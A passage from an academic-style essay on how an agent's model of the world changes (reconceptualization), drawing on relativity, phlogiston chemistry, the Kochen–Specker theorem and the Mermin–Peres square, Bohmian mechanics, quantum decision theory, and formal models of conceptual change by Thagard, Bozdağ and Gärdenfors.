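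The old model had three possibilities: the front beacon flashes first, the rear beacon flashes first, or they flash together. In the new model, a single possibility fits all three descriptions, each in a different frame. Even a physicist who knows everything about the flashes cannot say whether either beacon flashed first until someone specifies a frame. This is true only of events so far apart, and so close in time, that light could not travel from one to the other. For all other pairs, the order is the same in every frame.

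One can construct a common refinement here, but only by adding a fact that relativity does not include and no observation could reveal. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz held that one frame, at rest in the aether, gives the true time. If each possibility also specifies which frame that is, the old question has an answer again, and one can recover the relativistic description by ignoring the extra fact. The common refinement of the two astronomies, by contrast, needed only a list of bodies and their labels.

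### Phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. They thought a candle in a closed jar goes out because air can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier explained the same observation by saying that burning takes up oxygen, and that the candle goes out when too little is left in the jar.

A chemist who believed in phlogiston could ask whether the air in a jar was full of it or had room for more. Both answers assume that phlogiston exists, so neither describes the jar correctly, and chemists need a different question. In Kuhn's account, one evaluates a statement by first asking whether it is a candidate for being true or false, which depends on the classification in use, and only then asking whether the evidence supports it. On this view, "the air is full of phlogiston" is no longer a candidate once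 chemists have adopted Lavoisier's terms, though other philosophers would simply call it false.

Where earlier chemists described air as having absorbed phlogiston, Lavoisier described it as having lost oxygen. Joseph Priestley had produced a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly, and he called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it could absorb a lot of phlogiston. Lavoisier could reinterpret this as a report about oxygen. But replacing phlogiston with a lack of oxygen does not work everywhere. Some chemists identified phlogiston with the "inflammable air" that acids release from metals, which we call hydrogen, so in statements about metals and acids the counterpart of phlogiston may be hydrogen.

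### Three boxes

A puzzle adapted from a parable by the mathematician Ernst Specker shows how a common refinement can be impossible. There are three closed boxes. In the old model, each box either contains a gem or is empty, which gives eight possibilities. A visitor may open any two boxes, but never all three. Whichever two he chooses, he finds a gem in exactly one of them. In the new model, the possibilities are the results he might get from each pair.

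Each possibility in a common refinement would have to specify the contents of all three boxes, to recover the old description, and match what the visitor would find in any pair. But if each box is either full or empty, at least two of the three must be alike, and he never finds two alike. Adding more detail to the possibilities does not help. If the contents of a box could depend on which other box he opens, "the first box contains a gem" would no longer have a fixed truth value, and the old description would be lost. Quantum theory predicts this type of conflict for certain sets of measurements, though it takes more than three questions to produce one.

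### Special relativity as evidence about light

Steele and Stefánsson use special relativity as another counterexample to Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that old credences keep their ratios. Nineteenth-century physicists had never thought of the theory, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Relativity implies that it does not, so physicists who became aware of the theory and accepted it changed their relative confidence in answers they already understood.

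Suppose a physicist who knows only Newton's theory gives credence 0.95 to "the measured speed varies" and 0.05 to "it is constant". She then hears of relativity and gives it 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 keeps its old proportions, "varies" gets 0.57 and "constant" gets 0.03 + 0.4 = 0.43. The ratio between them has dropped from 19 to about 1.3. But if she assumes that Newton's theory is true, the ratio is still 19, as Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Rigidity rule requires.

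Their treatment captures how a theory can bear on an old question before anyone makes a new observation. It works because supporters of both theories can understand the question the same way. For example, a physicist can use a single clock to time light travelling to a mirror and back, whichever theory she believes.

To time light in one direction only, she needs synchronized clocks at both ends, and whether the clocks are synchronized depends on the reference frame. Steele and Stefánsson's model cannot represent this dependence, because the agent keeps all her basic propositions and each is true or false in every possibility. "The beacons flash at the same time" would therefore have to be true or false in each relativistic possibility, even with no frame specified. A modeller could take the sentence to mean "at the same time in the station's frame", but nothing in the model justifies choosing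 that frame over the ship's.

As in the party example, Steele and Stefánsson deny that the old sentences, here about the speed of light, come to express different propositions. They argue that a model of the agent's own perspective should treat what the sentences express before and after the change as the same. This is convincing for the round trip to the mirror, but less so for simultaneity, because there the new theory gives a reason to distinguish what the old sentence treated as one.

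### A new model as one more hypothesis

A critic might accept all these examples and still deny that reconceptualization is a separate kind of awareness change. The argument has five premises.

1. A model of the world is a hypothesis, and an agent can give it a credence.
2. Old and new hypotheses assign probabilities to the same possible observations.
3. When the agent first thinks of a model, she adds it to her list of hypotheses, which is an expansion (or, for those who believe in catch-alls, a refinement).
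4. She then raises or lowers its credence in the light of evidence, which is ordinary learning.
5. After that, she has nothing left to settle.

If all five are true, a reconceptualization is just an expansion at the level of theories, followed by ordinary learning. The argument would apply even to the third grade. Steele and Stefánsson discuss, but do not adopt, a model in which a physicist who knows of Newton's theory and relativity becomes aware of quantum theory by splitting it off from "other fundamental physical theory". De Canson's reader splits short stories off from "something else" in much the same way.

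Philosophers have developed the third and fourth premises while working on the problem of new theories, which is closely related to Glymour's problem of old evidence. Scientists often support a new theory with observations they made long before, but conditionalizing again on something they already know cannot change their credences. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose that an agent who thinks of a new hypothesis should go back and give it the prior it would have had, then work out how well it explains the old evidence.

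In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant, and all five test strips are positive for salmonella. She had assumed that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. The probability of five positives is then 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and 3.2 in 10,000 for a careless one. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If the three hypotheses had equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, even though she has run no more tests.

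The fourth premise needs some qualification. Bayesians are normally guaranteed that, if the true hypothesis is on their list, their predictions will eventually agree with its predictions. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021) prove that agents who follow Wenmackers and Romeijn's method lose this guarantee. An agent who keeps inventing hypotheses to fit past data may always favour the latest one. Sterkenburg and De Heide restore a version of the guarantee by changing the method, so this problem does not defeat the critic's argument.

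The second premise is harder to satisfy. Wenmackers and Romeijn assume that all the hypotheses assign probabilities to the same observations, but they note that even the inspector has to redescribe her evidence. At first she would have said that five dishes out of five were infected. Contaminated strips would not explain that, because they do not infect food, so the probability of five infected dishes would still be at most 3.2 in 10,000. The new hypothesis fits her evidence so well only because she now describes it as five positive strips. She can easily find a description that suits all three hypotheses. According to Kuhn, people with different classifications can use the same sentence to make different statements, and strong evidence for one statement need not be evidence for the other. But he also says that the classifications must largely agree, or nobody could learn the new one or compare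 the theories. So the second premise is usually true, though scientists may have to work to find a shared description.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework, a hypothesis consists only of the probabilities it assigns to observations. They say their article strictly concerns new hypotheses, not new theories. Relativity and Lorentz's theory of a true but undetectable frame predict the same observations, so they would count as one hypothesis, even though "the beacons really flash at the same time" could be true in only one of them.

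Earman had two doubts about taking the credence for new theories from a catch-all hypothesis. The first was that later theories would start with ever smaller credences, which Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid by leaving the credence of the catch-all indefinite. The second was that the procedure does not adequately describe scientific revolutions, which introduce radically new theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn believe that their approach escapes this doubt too, but acknowledge that they have considered only changes in which a new hypothesis comes out of the catch-all. Their method explains how a radically new theory can gain credence, but not how scientists reinterpret their earlier beliefs in light of it.

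### What becomes of the old propositions

The fifth premise is the one to reject. An agent may know how much credence to give a new model and still not know which of its propositions correspond to her old ones. She needs to know this to use her old evidence. A chemist who is certain that Lavoisier is right cannot use Priestley's results on "dephlogisticated air" until she has worked out that it was oxygen.

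She also needs to know it to pursue old goals. Suppose a mine owner tells his engineer to keep the air free of phlogiston, and the engineer then accepts the new chemistry. Taken literally, the instruction is now satisfied whatever he does, since there is no phlogiston. He could take it to mean keeping up the oxygen level or keeping out inflammable gas. If he filled the mine with nitrogen, he would achieve the second aim but suffocate the miners. He can learn from chemistry what each policy would do, but not which one the instruction now requires.

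De Canson holds that this question does not arise if all awareness growth is refinement, because every old proposition then persists in a fixed space of possibilities. On that view, "the beacons flash at the same time" was already true or false in every relativistic possibility before anyone had thought of relativity. It may have been false in all of them, because it assumed a single time for everyone, or true in those where the beacons flash together in the speaker's own frame. The fixed space guarantees an answer, but a physicist in 1905 would still have had to find it.

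A better reply for the critic is to treat claims about the correspondence as hypotheses too. The chemist might give credence 0.9 to "Priestley's gas was oxygen", repeat Priestley's experiment, and conditionalize on the result. This works well for evidence, because there is usually a fact about what an earlier scientist had in his jar. It also works for any change of the first grade, because the common refinement shows exactly how the old propositions divide among the new ones. In these cases, the critic can fairly say that the rest is ordinary learning.

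It works less well when there is no fact to discover. If someone who believes in absolute time asks for two beacons that flash at the same moment, no experiment will show which frame the request refers to. The person may have had a purpose that determines the frame, such as signalling to the station's crew. If not, the agent has to choose, and different choices lead to different actions. The critic is right that an agent can handle its credences in whole theories by expansion and learning, in all three grades. But those credences do not determine how to carry over an old goal, and in the second and third grades there may be no further fact about the world that does.

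## From a classical to a quantum model: a case with no common refinement

The three boxes are imaginary, but real quantities in quantum theory lead to the same kind of contradiction. To see how, one has to know what a state is in each model.

### What a state fixes

In classical physics, the state of a system gives every quantity a value at the same time. For example, the masses, positions and velocities of the balls on a billiard table determine how much energy each ball has and how far apart any two of them are. A measurement reveals a value that the quantity already had.

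A quantum state gives a probability to each possible result of each measurement, and makes only some results certain. The simplest example is *spin*, a property that makes an electron behave like a tiny magnet. A physicist can measure an electron's spin along any direction, and always gets one of two results, "up" (written +1) or "down" (−1). If an electron is certain to be up along one direction, its probability of being up along another direction, at an angle θ to the first, is

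(1 + cos θ)/2.

This probability is 3/4 at 60° and 1/2 at 90°. An electron that is certain to be up vertically is therefore equally likely to be up or down horizontally, and no quantum state makes both results certain. A physicist also cannot measure the electron's spin along both directions at once. Quantities that one can measure together are called *compatible*.

These limits alone do not show that the electron lacks a definite spin along each direction. It may have all of these spins, and the quantum state may just be an incomplete description. *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) gives such a model, simplified from one of Bell's. Each electron carries a hidden arrow that points in a random direction. The electron's spin along a chosen direction depends on the sum of this arrow and an equally long arrow that points in the direction where "up" is certain.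 If the sum is less than 90° from the chosen direction, the spin is up, and otherwise it is down. Over all possible hidden arrows, the results have exactly the probabilities given above. So for the spin of a single electron, there is a common refinement, whose possibilities specify both the quantum state and the hidden arrow.

### Propositions that are not Boolean

Ordinary propositions form a *Boolean* algebra, in which "not", "and" and "or" obey the same laws as operations on sets. One of these laws, distributivity, makes "A and (B or C)" equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". If a book is a paperback and is either a novel or poetry, it is either a paperback novel or paperback poetry.

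Quantum states are directions in a *Hilbert space*, a kind of geometrical space that may have many dimensions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* explains, a quantum proposition corresponds to a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and not to just any set of states. For vertical and horizontal spin, one can picture the space as an ordinary plane whose axes stand for "up vertically" and "down vertically". The diagonal halfway between them stands for "up horizontally".

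In 1936, Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed reading "A and B" as the overlap of two subspaces, and "A or B" as the smallest subspace that contains both. Let A be "up horizontally" (the diagonal), and let B be "up vertically" and C "down vertically" (the two axes). The smallest subspace that contains both axes is the whole plane, so "B or C" is true in every state, and "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to A. But the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, which is not a state, so "A and B" and "A and C" are never true, and neither is "(A and B) or (A and C)". Distributivity fails, so these propositions do not form a Boolean algebra.

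The philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded that classical logic is mistaken. A less drastic view is that the propositions are about measurement results. "B or C" is then true because measuring vertical spin is certain to give either up or down, whether or not the electron had either value beforehand. Propositions about compatible quantities still form a Boolean algebra.

A single electron has a common refinement even though distributivity fails for it, so that failure does not rule one out. Ruling one out requires finding quantities that cannot all be assigned values without contradicting quantum theory.

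### The Mermin–Peres square

Around 1990, Asher Peres and David Mermin found nine such quantities for a pair of particles like electrons. X₁ is the spin of particle 1 along direction x, Y₂ is the spin of particle 2 along direction y, and so on, where x, y and z are at right angles to one another. X₁X₂ is +1 if the two x spins agree and −1 if they differ. A physicist can measure X₁X₂ without finding out what either spin is.

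| | Left | Middle | Right | Product of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | X₁ | X₂ | X₁X₂ | +1 |
| Middle | Y₂ | Y₁ | Y₁Y₂ | +1 |
| Bottom | X₁Y₂ | X₂Y₁ | Z₁Z₂ | +1 |
| Product of the column | +1 | +1 | −1 | |

Each of the nine quantities can be +1 or −1, and the three in any row or column are compatible. According to quantum theory, whoever measures a whole row or column will get three results whose product is the number in the table. The products follow from the rules for multiplying the operators that represent spins:

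- Any spin operator multiplied by itself gives 1.
- Operators for different particles can change places freely.
- For a single particle, XY = iZ and YX = −iZ, where i is the square root of −1. So XYZ = i and YXZ = −i.

In the top row, X₁ · X₂ · X₁X₂ contains X₁ twice and X₂ twice, which gives 1. The middle row and the first two columns work the same way. In the bottom row, particle 1 contributes X₁Y₁Z₁ = i and particle 2 contributes Y₂X₂Z₂ = −i, so the product is 1. In the right column, the order is X, Y, Z for both particles, so the product is i · i = −1.

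Suppose that all nine quantities had values before anyone measured them, and that each measurement simply revealed those values. Multiplying all nine values row by row gives 1 · 1 · 1 = 1, and multiplying them column by column gives 1 · 1 · (−1) = −1. But both calculations multiply the same nine numbers, so they cannot give different results.

There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign +1 or −1 to the nine quantities, and none of them obeys all six rules. If every value is +1, only the right column breaks its rule. Changing any one value flips the sign of the product in one row and one column, so the number of broken rules stays odd.

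*Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn this into a test. The experimenter adds the average products of the three rows and the first two columns, then subtracts the average product of the right column. If the quantities have fixed values, the total is at most 4, but quantum theory predicts 6 for every state of the particles. The experimenter cannot run the test by measuring each particle's spins separately, because the bottom row would then require both the x and y spins of the same particle, which are incompatible.

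### The Kochen–Specker theorem

The square is a simple proof of a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. The *dimension* of a quantum system is the largest number of results that a single measurement can distinguish with certainty. It is 2 for the spin of one electron and 4 for the spins of a pair. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Kochen-Specker Theorem*, every quantum system of dimension 3 or more has a set of quantities for which these two conditions contradict each other:

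1. Every quantity in the set has a definite value.
2. Whenever A, B and C are compatible, the value of C is the sum of the values of A and B if C = A + B, and their product if C = A · B.

Kochen and Specker's original proof used 117 yes-or-no quantities in three dimensions. In 1996, Cabello and two co-authors found a proof in four dimensions that needs only 18, the smallest possible number. The 18 quantities form nine groups of four, and exactly one quantity in each group must be "yes", so the groups contain nine "yes" entries in total. But every quantity belongs to two groups, so the total must also be even, which is a contradiction.

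Both proofs rely on *noncontextuality*, the assumption that the value of a quantity does not depend on which compatible quantities one measures with it. In the square, this assumption requires X₁X₂ to have the same value in the top row as in the right column. The theorem does not apply to the spin of a single electron because, as Mermin notes, no quantity there belongs to two incompatible groups.

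The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two other assumptions: that all quantities have definite values at all times, and that each property of a system corresponds to exactly one operator of a certain type. Anyone who accepts quantum theory has to give up at least one of the three assumptions.

Suppose an agent's old model gives each of the nine quantities a fixed value, and its new model is quantum theory. In a common refinement, each possibility would have to specify all nine values, to recover the old description, and also obey the six rules. By the theorem, no possibility can do both, so models of awareness that presuppose a joint, finer state space cannot represent this change.

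In the lattice of Heifetz and his co-authors, any two vocabularies have a join. Merging all the yes-or-no facts about the square gives a space with 512 states. But an agent that accepts quantum theory has to give every state credence 0, although its credences must sum to 1. For any single row or column, the agent has ordinary credences, divided among the four permitted combinations of results. These six sets of credences, one for each row and column, agree wherever they overlap, but no single credence function can yield all six.

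David Meyer raised a doubt about the theorem in 1999. No experimenter can aim a device with perfect precision, and one can assign values that satisfy Kochen and Specker's rules if one uses only directions with rational coordinates. These directions come as close as one likes to those in the proof, so perhaps experimenters only ever measure along them. Cabello answered this in 2002 with nine rational directions for which fixed values lead to predictions that differ measurably from quantum theory's. Meyer's proposal also requires spin to exist along some directions in space and not others, which is hard to believe.

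### Listing only settings and results

A critic might still deny that the move to quantum theory is a new kind of awareness change, because the agent can limit her list of possibilities to what experimenters do and see. For the square, each possibility would specify the row or column measured and the three results. The three rows and three columns each permit four combinations of results, which makes 24 possibilities. Someone who believes in fixed values could add the 24 combinations that break a rule, and both sides could then use the list of 48 to compare their theories. This list is an ordinary state space, and its propositions form a Boolean algebra.

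This reply works for prediction and learning, but it gives up the old propositions about quantities that nobody measures. The list no longer contains "the two x spins agree". Instead, it has "someone measures the top row and finds that they agree" and "someone measures the right column and finds that they agree", and both are false if nobody measures the row or the column. An agent that wanted the spins to agree could switch to wanting measurements to show agreement. But that is much like defining a goal over the agent's inputs, which de Blanc found unsatisfactory, and it would give the agent no reason to care about unmeasured spins.

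The critic could instead use the quantum states as the possibilities and count every set of them as a proposition, which also gives a Boolean algebra. However, a state may leave both results of a measurement possible, so "X₁ is not certain to be +1" does not mean "X₁ is certain to be −1". The old question of whether X₁ is +1 or −1 now has a third answer, "neither is certain". An agent can therefore adopt quantum theory without changing its logic, but it still cannot recover the old description by adding fixed values for all nine quantities to each quantum state.

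### Bohm's definite positions

In 1952, David Bohm published a theory in which every particle always has a definite position. The quantum state acts as a wave that guides the particles, and the wave and particles together explain the results of experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* describes how the theory agrees with the usual quantum predictions if the particles' initial positions are random in the right way. Each possibility in the theory specifies both the wave and all the positions, so the agent again has a single underlying state space.

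Bohm's theory gives a common refinement for old propositions about where things are. For example, "This atom is in the left half of the box" is always either true or false in the theory. An agent with the goal of making diamond could keep that goal, because whether something is diamond depends on how its carbon atoms are arranged.

Other old quantities are not preserved as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Kochen-Specker Theorem*, Bohm's theory escapes the theorem because position is its only basic quantity and because it rejects noncontextuality. The result of a spin measurement depends on how someone carries it out, so X₁X₂ might be +1 if she measures it with the rest of the top row and −1 with the rest of the right column.

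Contextual values can satisfy all six rules. Each row and column has four permitted combinations, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to fill in the square. In every one of them, at least one quantity has one value in its row and another in its column. "The two x spins agree" therefore has no fixed truth value until one specifies how to measure the spins, just as "the beacons flash at the same time" has none until one chooses a reference frame. For such quantities, Bohm's theory reduces the third grade of reconceptualization to the second.

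Contextual values also leave something unexplained. Mermin points out that if one measures a quantity many times, the results occur in the same proportions whichever compatible quantities one measures with it. Fixed values would explain this, but if the value can depend on the other measurements, it is puzzling that the proportions never do. In Bohm's theory, each particle's velocity can also depend on where all the others are at that instant, however far away. Bell proved that any theory with hidden values needs some influence of this kind to match the quantum predictions.

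### Decoherence and large objects

Another objection is that most human goals concern objects much larger than electrons, and classical descriptions of these may remain nearly true. When electrons pass through a screen with two slits, adding the probabilities for "it went through the left slit" and "it went through the right slit" does not correctly predict where they will land, because the two parts of the wave interfere. But if enough stray particles scatter off each electron on the way, the interference disappears and the simple sum is correct. Physicists call this loss of interference *decoherence*.

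The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003) gives the example of a speck of dust with a radius of 10⁻⁵ cm. After a microsecond in air, there is practically no interference between positions more than about 10⁻¹³ cm apart, roughly the width of a proton. In many models of decoherence, objects also follow paths very close to those that Newton's laws predict.

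This helps an agent with ordinary goals. If it wants to keep dust off a lens, it can go on treating "there is dust on the lens" as simply true or false. De Blanc's agent, which wants to hold a region at a certain temperature, could probably keep its goal too. But the correspondence between old and new possibilities is now only approximate, and the agent has to decide how close an approximation to accept.

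Decoherence also does not ensure that every old proposition about a large object has a definite truth value, because it depends on how the object interacts with its surroundings. Physicists have shielded some superconducting devices well enough to observe interference between different large-scale currents, and an old proposition about such a current may have no definite truth value.

Decoherence also doesn't explain why a measurement has a single result. After decoherence, the combined quantum state of the speck and the air still has a part for each of the two places the speck might be. Bohm's theory adds a fact about where the speck really is. On the many-worlds interpretation, both parts are real, and there is dust on the lens in one but not in the other. The agent then has to decide how much each part matters. It can weight them by their quantum probabilities, but a goal formulated for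 a single world does not require this.

### Decision theory with quantum states

Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky, in *Non-Classical Expected Utility Theory*, extend Savage's theory to non-classical state spaces. Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty*, replace the set of states with a Hilbert space. They are interested in human psychology. For example, a shopper may be unable to judge a fur coat by its beauty and by the animals' suffering at the same time, much as a physicist cannot measure two incompatible spins together.

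Their agent chooses between *quantum lotteries*, each of which consists of a measurement and a prize for every result. From five axioms about choice, they prove that the agent acts as if it had a utility u for each prize and a probability β for each result. The value of a lottery that pays prize xᵢ for result Pᵢ is then

U = Σ u(xᵢ)β(Pᵢ).

Danilov and colleagues' "no framing" axiom has the most bearing on the square. It implies that the agent values a bet on X₁X₂ equally whether someone measures the top row or the right column. This is trivial in a classical theory, because all bets can be expressed in terms of the same finest possibilities. A Hilbert space has no single set of finest possibilities, so they have to assume the axiom separately. Their agent's probabilities are therefore noncontextual, although no assignment of values to the square's observables could be.

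They also prove that, for its choices to be consistent before and after it learns something, the agent must update its beliefs by the rule physicists already use for the effect of a measurement on a quantum state. This rule differs from conditionalization when quantities are incompatible. Suppose the agent is certain that an electron's spin is up vertically, then measures it horizontally and finds that it is up. Its credence in "up vertically" falls from 1 to 1/2, whereas conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. The order in which the agent makes two measurements can therefore affect what it believes afterwards.

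However, these theories describe choice and learning within one Hilbert space. They include classical decision theory as the special case in which all quantities are compatible, but they do not model an agent that moves from a classical state space to the Hilbert space. The prizes are also separate from the states, so the agent's utilities for them never need translating.

An agent with goals about the particles themselves would have this problem. Suppose its old goal gives it a score of 1 if an electron is up both vertically and horizontally, and 0 otherwise. It could try to carry the goal over by measuring one spin and then the other, which Danilov and colleagues call a compound measurement. But the result can depend on the order of the measurements, which the old goal doesn't specify. For an electron that is certain to be up vertically, the probability of getting "up" twice is 1 · 1/2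 = 1/2 if the agent measures vertical spin first, but 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 if it measures horizontal spin first.

A goal is easier to carry over if it gives one point for each of the two directions in which the electron is up. In quantum theory, the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even for incompatible quantities, so the expected score for this electron is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. But a physicist who measured the total score as a single quantity would get about 1.71 or 0.29, never the 0, 1 or 2 points possible in the old model.

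## Formal models of conceptual change

The quantum decision theory of Danilov and his colleagues describes an agent that already thinks in quantum terms, but not how the agent came to adopt them. Other researchers have tried to model a change of terms directly. A complete model would translate between the old terms and the new ones, and specify what credences and preferences the agent should have after the change. The models below serve different purposes, and each covers only part of this.

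### Thagard's network of concepts

The philosopher Paul Thagard represents a science's concepts as a network. As Bozdağ explains in a chapter written with Matteo De Benedetto, the network has nodes for concepts, such as "canary", and for individual objects, such as Tweety. Four kinds of links connect them:

- *Kind-links*: a canary is a kind of bird.
- *Part-links*: a beak is a part of a bird.
- *Rule-links*: canaries are yellow.
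- *Instance-links*: Tweety is a canary.

Scientists change the network by adding, removing or moving nodes and links. Thagard ranks these changes from the least to the most radical:

1. Adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale").
2. Adding a rule ("whales eat sardines").
3. Adding a part ("whales have spleens").
4. Adding a kind-link ("a dolphin is a kind of whale").
5. Adding a concept, such as "sound wave".
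6. Collapsing a distinction between kinds, as Darwin did with species and varieties.
7. Reorganizing a hierarchy, as Darwin did when he moved humans in among the animals, or Copernicus when he moved the Earth in among the planets.
8. Switching trees, which means changing the principle behind the whole hierarchy. Biologists before Darwin grouped living things by their form, whereas Darwin grouped them by descent.

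(Thagard counts nine kinds of change, because he separates weak rules from strong ones.)

Thagard argued that theories of belief revision, such as AGM, can represent only the first two items on this list. Adding an instance or a rule leaves the rest of the network unchanged, but the other changes may force scientists to rearrange whole hierarchies of kinds and parts.

His ranking measures how much scientists have to rearrange, not how hard it is to translate between the old network and the new one. The Copernican revolution ranks near the top, yet the two classifications of the planets have a simple common refinement. Even the classifications before and after Darwin's change of principle seem to have one. A biologist can record, for every animal, both which others it resembles and which it is related to, and anyone with these records could recover either classification. By contrast, a physicist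 who gives up absolute time might leave "event", "before" and "after" where they were in the network, yet have no answer to the question of which beacon flashed first.

The network contains no credences. Thagard does compare two conceptual systems by their explanatory coherence, but only after the changes have taken place.

### Bozdağ's revision of conceptual structures

Bozdağ and De Benedetto respond to Thagard with a theory much like belief revision, except that the agent revises a network of concepts instead of a set of beliefs. Their *conceptual structure* consists of a set of concepts, a set of objects, and a list of the pairs that stand in each of Thagard's four relations.

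A structure counts as consistent only if it is a *conceptual hierarchy*. Its kinds form a tree, with one concept at the top and a single path up to it from each of the others. Its parts also form such a tree. Subkinds inherit the rules of their kinds, so if mammals breathe air and whales are mammals, then whales breathe air. An object can be an instance of two concepts only if one is a kind of the other. This last condition is very close to Kuhn's no-overlap principle.

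To revise its structure, an agent goes through three steps:

1. It merges the old structure with the new information and adds any links that follow from the two together.
2. Within the merged structure, it looks for hierarchies that it could not enlarge without making them inconsistent. It prefers those that contain all the new information.
3. It keeps what its most preferred hierarchies have in common. If the result is not a hierarchy, it repeats the second and third steps on what is left.

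Each repetition makes the structure smaller, so the agent always reaches a hierarchy in the end, though possibly an empty one.

In one of Bozdağ and De Benedetto's examples, the old structure classes humans and whales as mammals, and orcas as whales. The new information is that orcas are fish and that Bob is an orca. Merging the two puts orcas under both whales and fish, so the kinds no longer form a tree. Because the new information has priority, orcas are no longer classed as whales or mammals. The agent also loses the links from humans and whales to mammals. These links don't conflict with the new information about orcas, but keeping them would leave two trees, one with fish at the top and one with mammals, and a hierarchy can have only one.

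Bozdağ and De Benedetto compare this to the loss of knowledge that Kuhn observed in scientific revolutions. They add that a weaker definition of a hierarchy would let the agent keep both trees. The weaker definition seems better, because an agent that hears something surprising about orcas has no reason to stop believing that humans are mammals.

To remove information, the agent deletes it and then restores a hierarchy by the same method. It can combine removals and revisions to make every change on Thagard's list except switching trees. For example, suppose an agent classes whales as fish, and both fish and mammals as animals. It can delete the link from whales to fish and then add one from whales to mammals.

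Most of the AGM postulates that Bozdağ and De Benedetto consider have counterparts in this model. One that fails is *recovery*, which requires that an agent that removes a belief and then adds it back has all its old beliefs again. For example, an agent might have a structure in which orcas are mammals and Bob is both. If it removes the link from orcas to mammals, neither concept is a kind of the other, so Bob can't be an instance of both. If the agent keeps "Bob is a mammal", it gives up "Bob is an orca", and putting the deleted link back will not restore that belief. Many logicians reject recovery for ordinary beliefs too, so its failure is not a serious objection to the model.

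A more serious limitation is that the agent translates old concepts into new ones by name, so "planet" is the same concept before and after a revision. This can cause mistakes when scientists keep a word but start to use it differently. Suppose a follower of Ptolemy has the rule "planets cross the night sky" and then makes the Earth a kind of planet. The Earth inherits the rule, so his new structure implies that the Earth crosses the night sky. He could not detect the error within the model, because a structure cannot contain negative information such as "the Earth does not cross the night sky".

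A structure also cannot express that an old term and a new one mean the same. The closest it could come is a pair of links that make each concept a kind of the other, but a hierarchy does not allow such loops. Bozdağ and De Benedetto work through an abstract case of this form, which we can put in chemical terms. Suppose that "inflammable air" and "hydrogen" are kinds of each other, and that "gas from iron" and "gas from zinc" are kinds of both. The agent could break the loop by keeping one of its two links. If it has no preference, it gives up both, which leaves the two gases under two unrelated concepts. That is not a hierarchy either, so the agent has to put both gases under "hydrogen" or both under "inflammable air". If it again has no preference, it ends up with "gas from iron" and "gas from zinc" and no links at all. A chemist who knew that the two words meant the same would have seen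 that the options were equivalent.

Bozdağ and De Benedetto leave out tree switching because it changes how the links are interpreted rather than the structure they form. When biologists began to read "is a kind of" as a claim about descent, many links could stay in place, and the model would treat these as unchanged. Bozdağ and De Benedetto suggest that an extended version might cover such cases.

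Bozdağ and De Benedetto's model has no credences. Its preference ordering ranks conceptual structures, not the outcomes an agent might want. The ordering could depend, for instance, on how well experiments have confirmed each structure or on how simple it is. They deliberately leave this open, so whoever applies the model has to supply the ordering as well as the new information.

### Conceptual spaces

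Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts geometrically, as parts of a *conceptual space*. Colours, for example, form a space with dimensions of hue, brightness and saturation, and "red" is a region of it. *Theory change as dimensional change* (Gärdenfors and Zenker, 2013) uses such spaces to describe how scientific theories develop. *Communication, Rationality, and Conceptual Changes in Scientific Theories* (Zenker and Gärdenfors, 2014) explains that this means treating a scientific framework as a spatial structure instead of a linguistic one. Gärdenfors and Zenker therefore start from what scientists measure, whereas Kuhn started from sentences that resist translation.

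Gärdenfors and Zenker distinguish five types of change:

1. Adding or deleting special laws.
2. Changing the scale or metric of a dimension.
3. Changing how important the dimensions are.
4. Changing which dimensions are separable from one another.
5. Adding or deleting dimensions.

In their view, only the most extreme change, in which scientists replace dimensions, comes close to a revolution. Other conceptual changes are more gradual and easier to explain as rational.

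A simple example suggests how these types relate to the kinds of awareness change defined earlier. Suppose a physicist describes samples of gas by their pressure, volume and temperature, so each possible condition of a sample is a point in a three-dimensional space. If she adopts a law that relates the three quantities, she rules out most of the points but can still conceive of them, so this is ordinary learning. If she starts to measure temperature from absolute zero instead of the freezing point of water, she only relabels the points. If she decides that pressure matters more than volume, she changes which samples count as similar, but the possibilities stay the same. If she adds a dimension for humidity, she splits every point into several, which is orthogonal growth, and deleting that dimension merges those points again.

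A change in separability is harder to classify. Two dimensions are separable if one can give something a value on one of them without giving it a value on the other. Gärdenfors and Zenker's case study is the development from Newton's mechanics to special relativity, and the two beacons show what happens to space and time in that transition. In Newton's physics, the time between two flashes has nothing to do with the distance between them. In relativity, the distance in one frame affects the time in another. Observers on the space station find that the flashes are one light-second apart and simultaneous. Observers on the ship that travels from A towards B find that they are 1.25 light-seconds and 0.75 seconds apart. They agree on neither the distance nor the time, but they do agree on the square of the distance minus the square of the time:

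1² − 0² = 1.25² − 0.75² = 1.

Space and time now share a single metric, which gives the same result in every frame.

The geometry gives the exact conversion from the station's measurements to the ship's, but it does not determine which frame an old request for simultaneous flashes refers to. More generally, an agent can carry over its old values on any dimension that survives a change of theory. If scientists replace the dimension, somebody still has to work out which new values, if any, match an old one, and a classification of changes cannot determine this. The classification also does not represent credences or preferences. The "importance" of a dimension is its weight in the framework, not how much anybody wants more of what it measures.

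### Does awareness alone change what an agent should believe?

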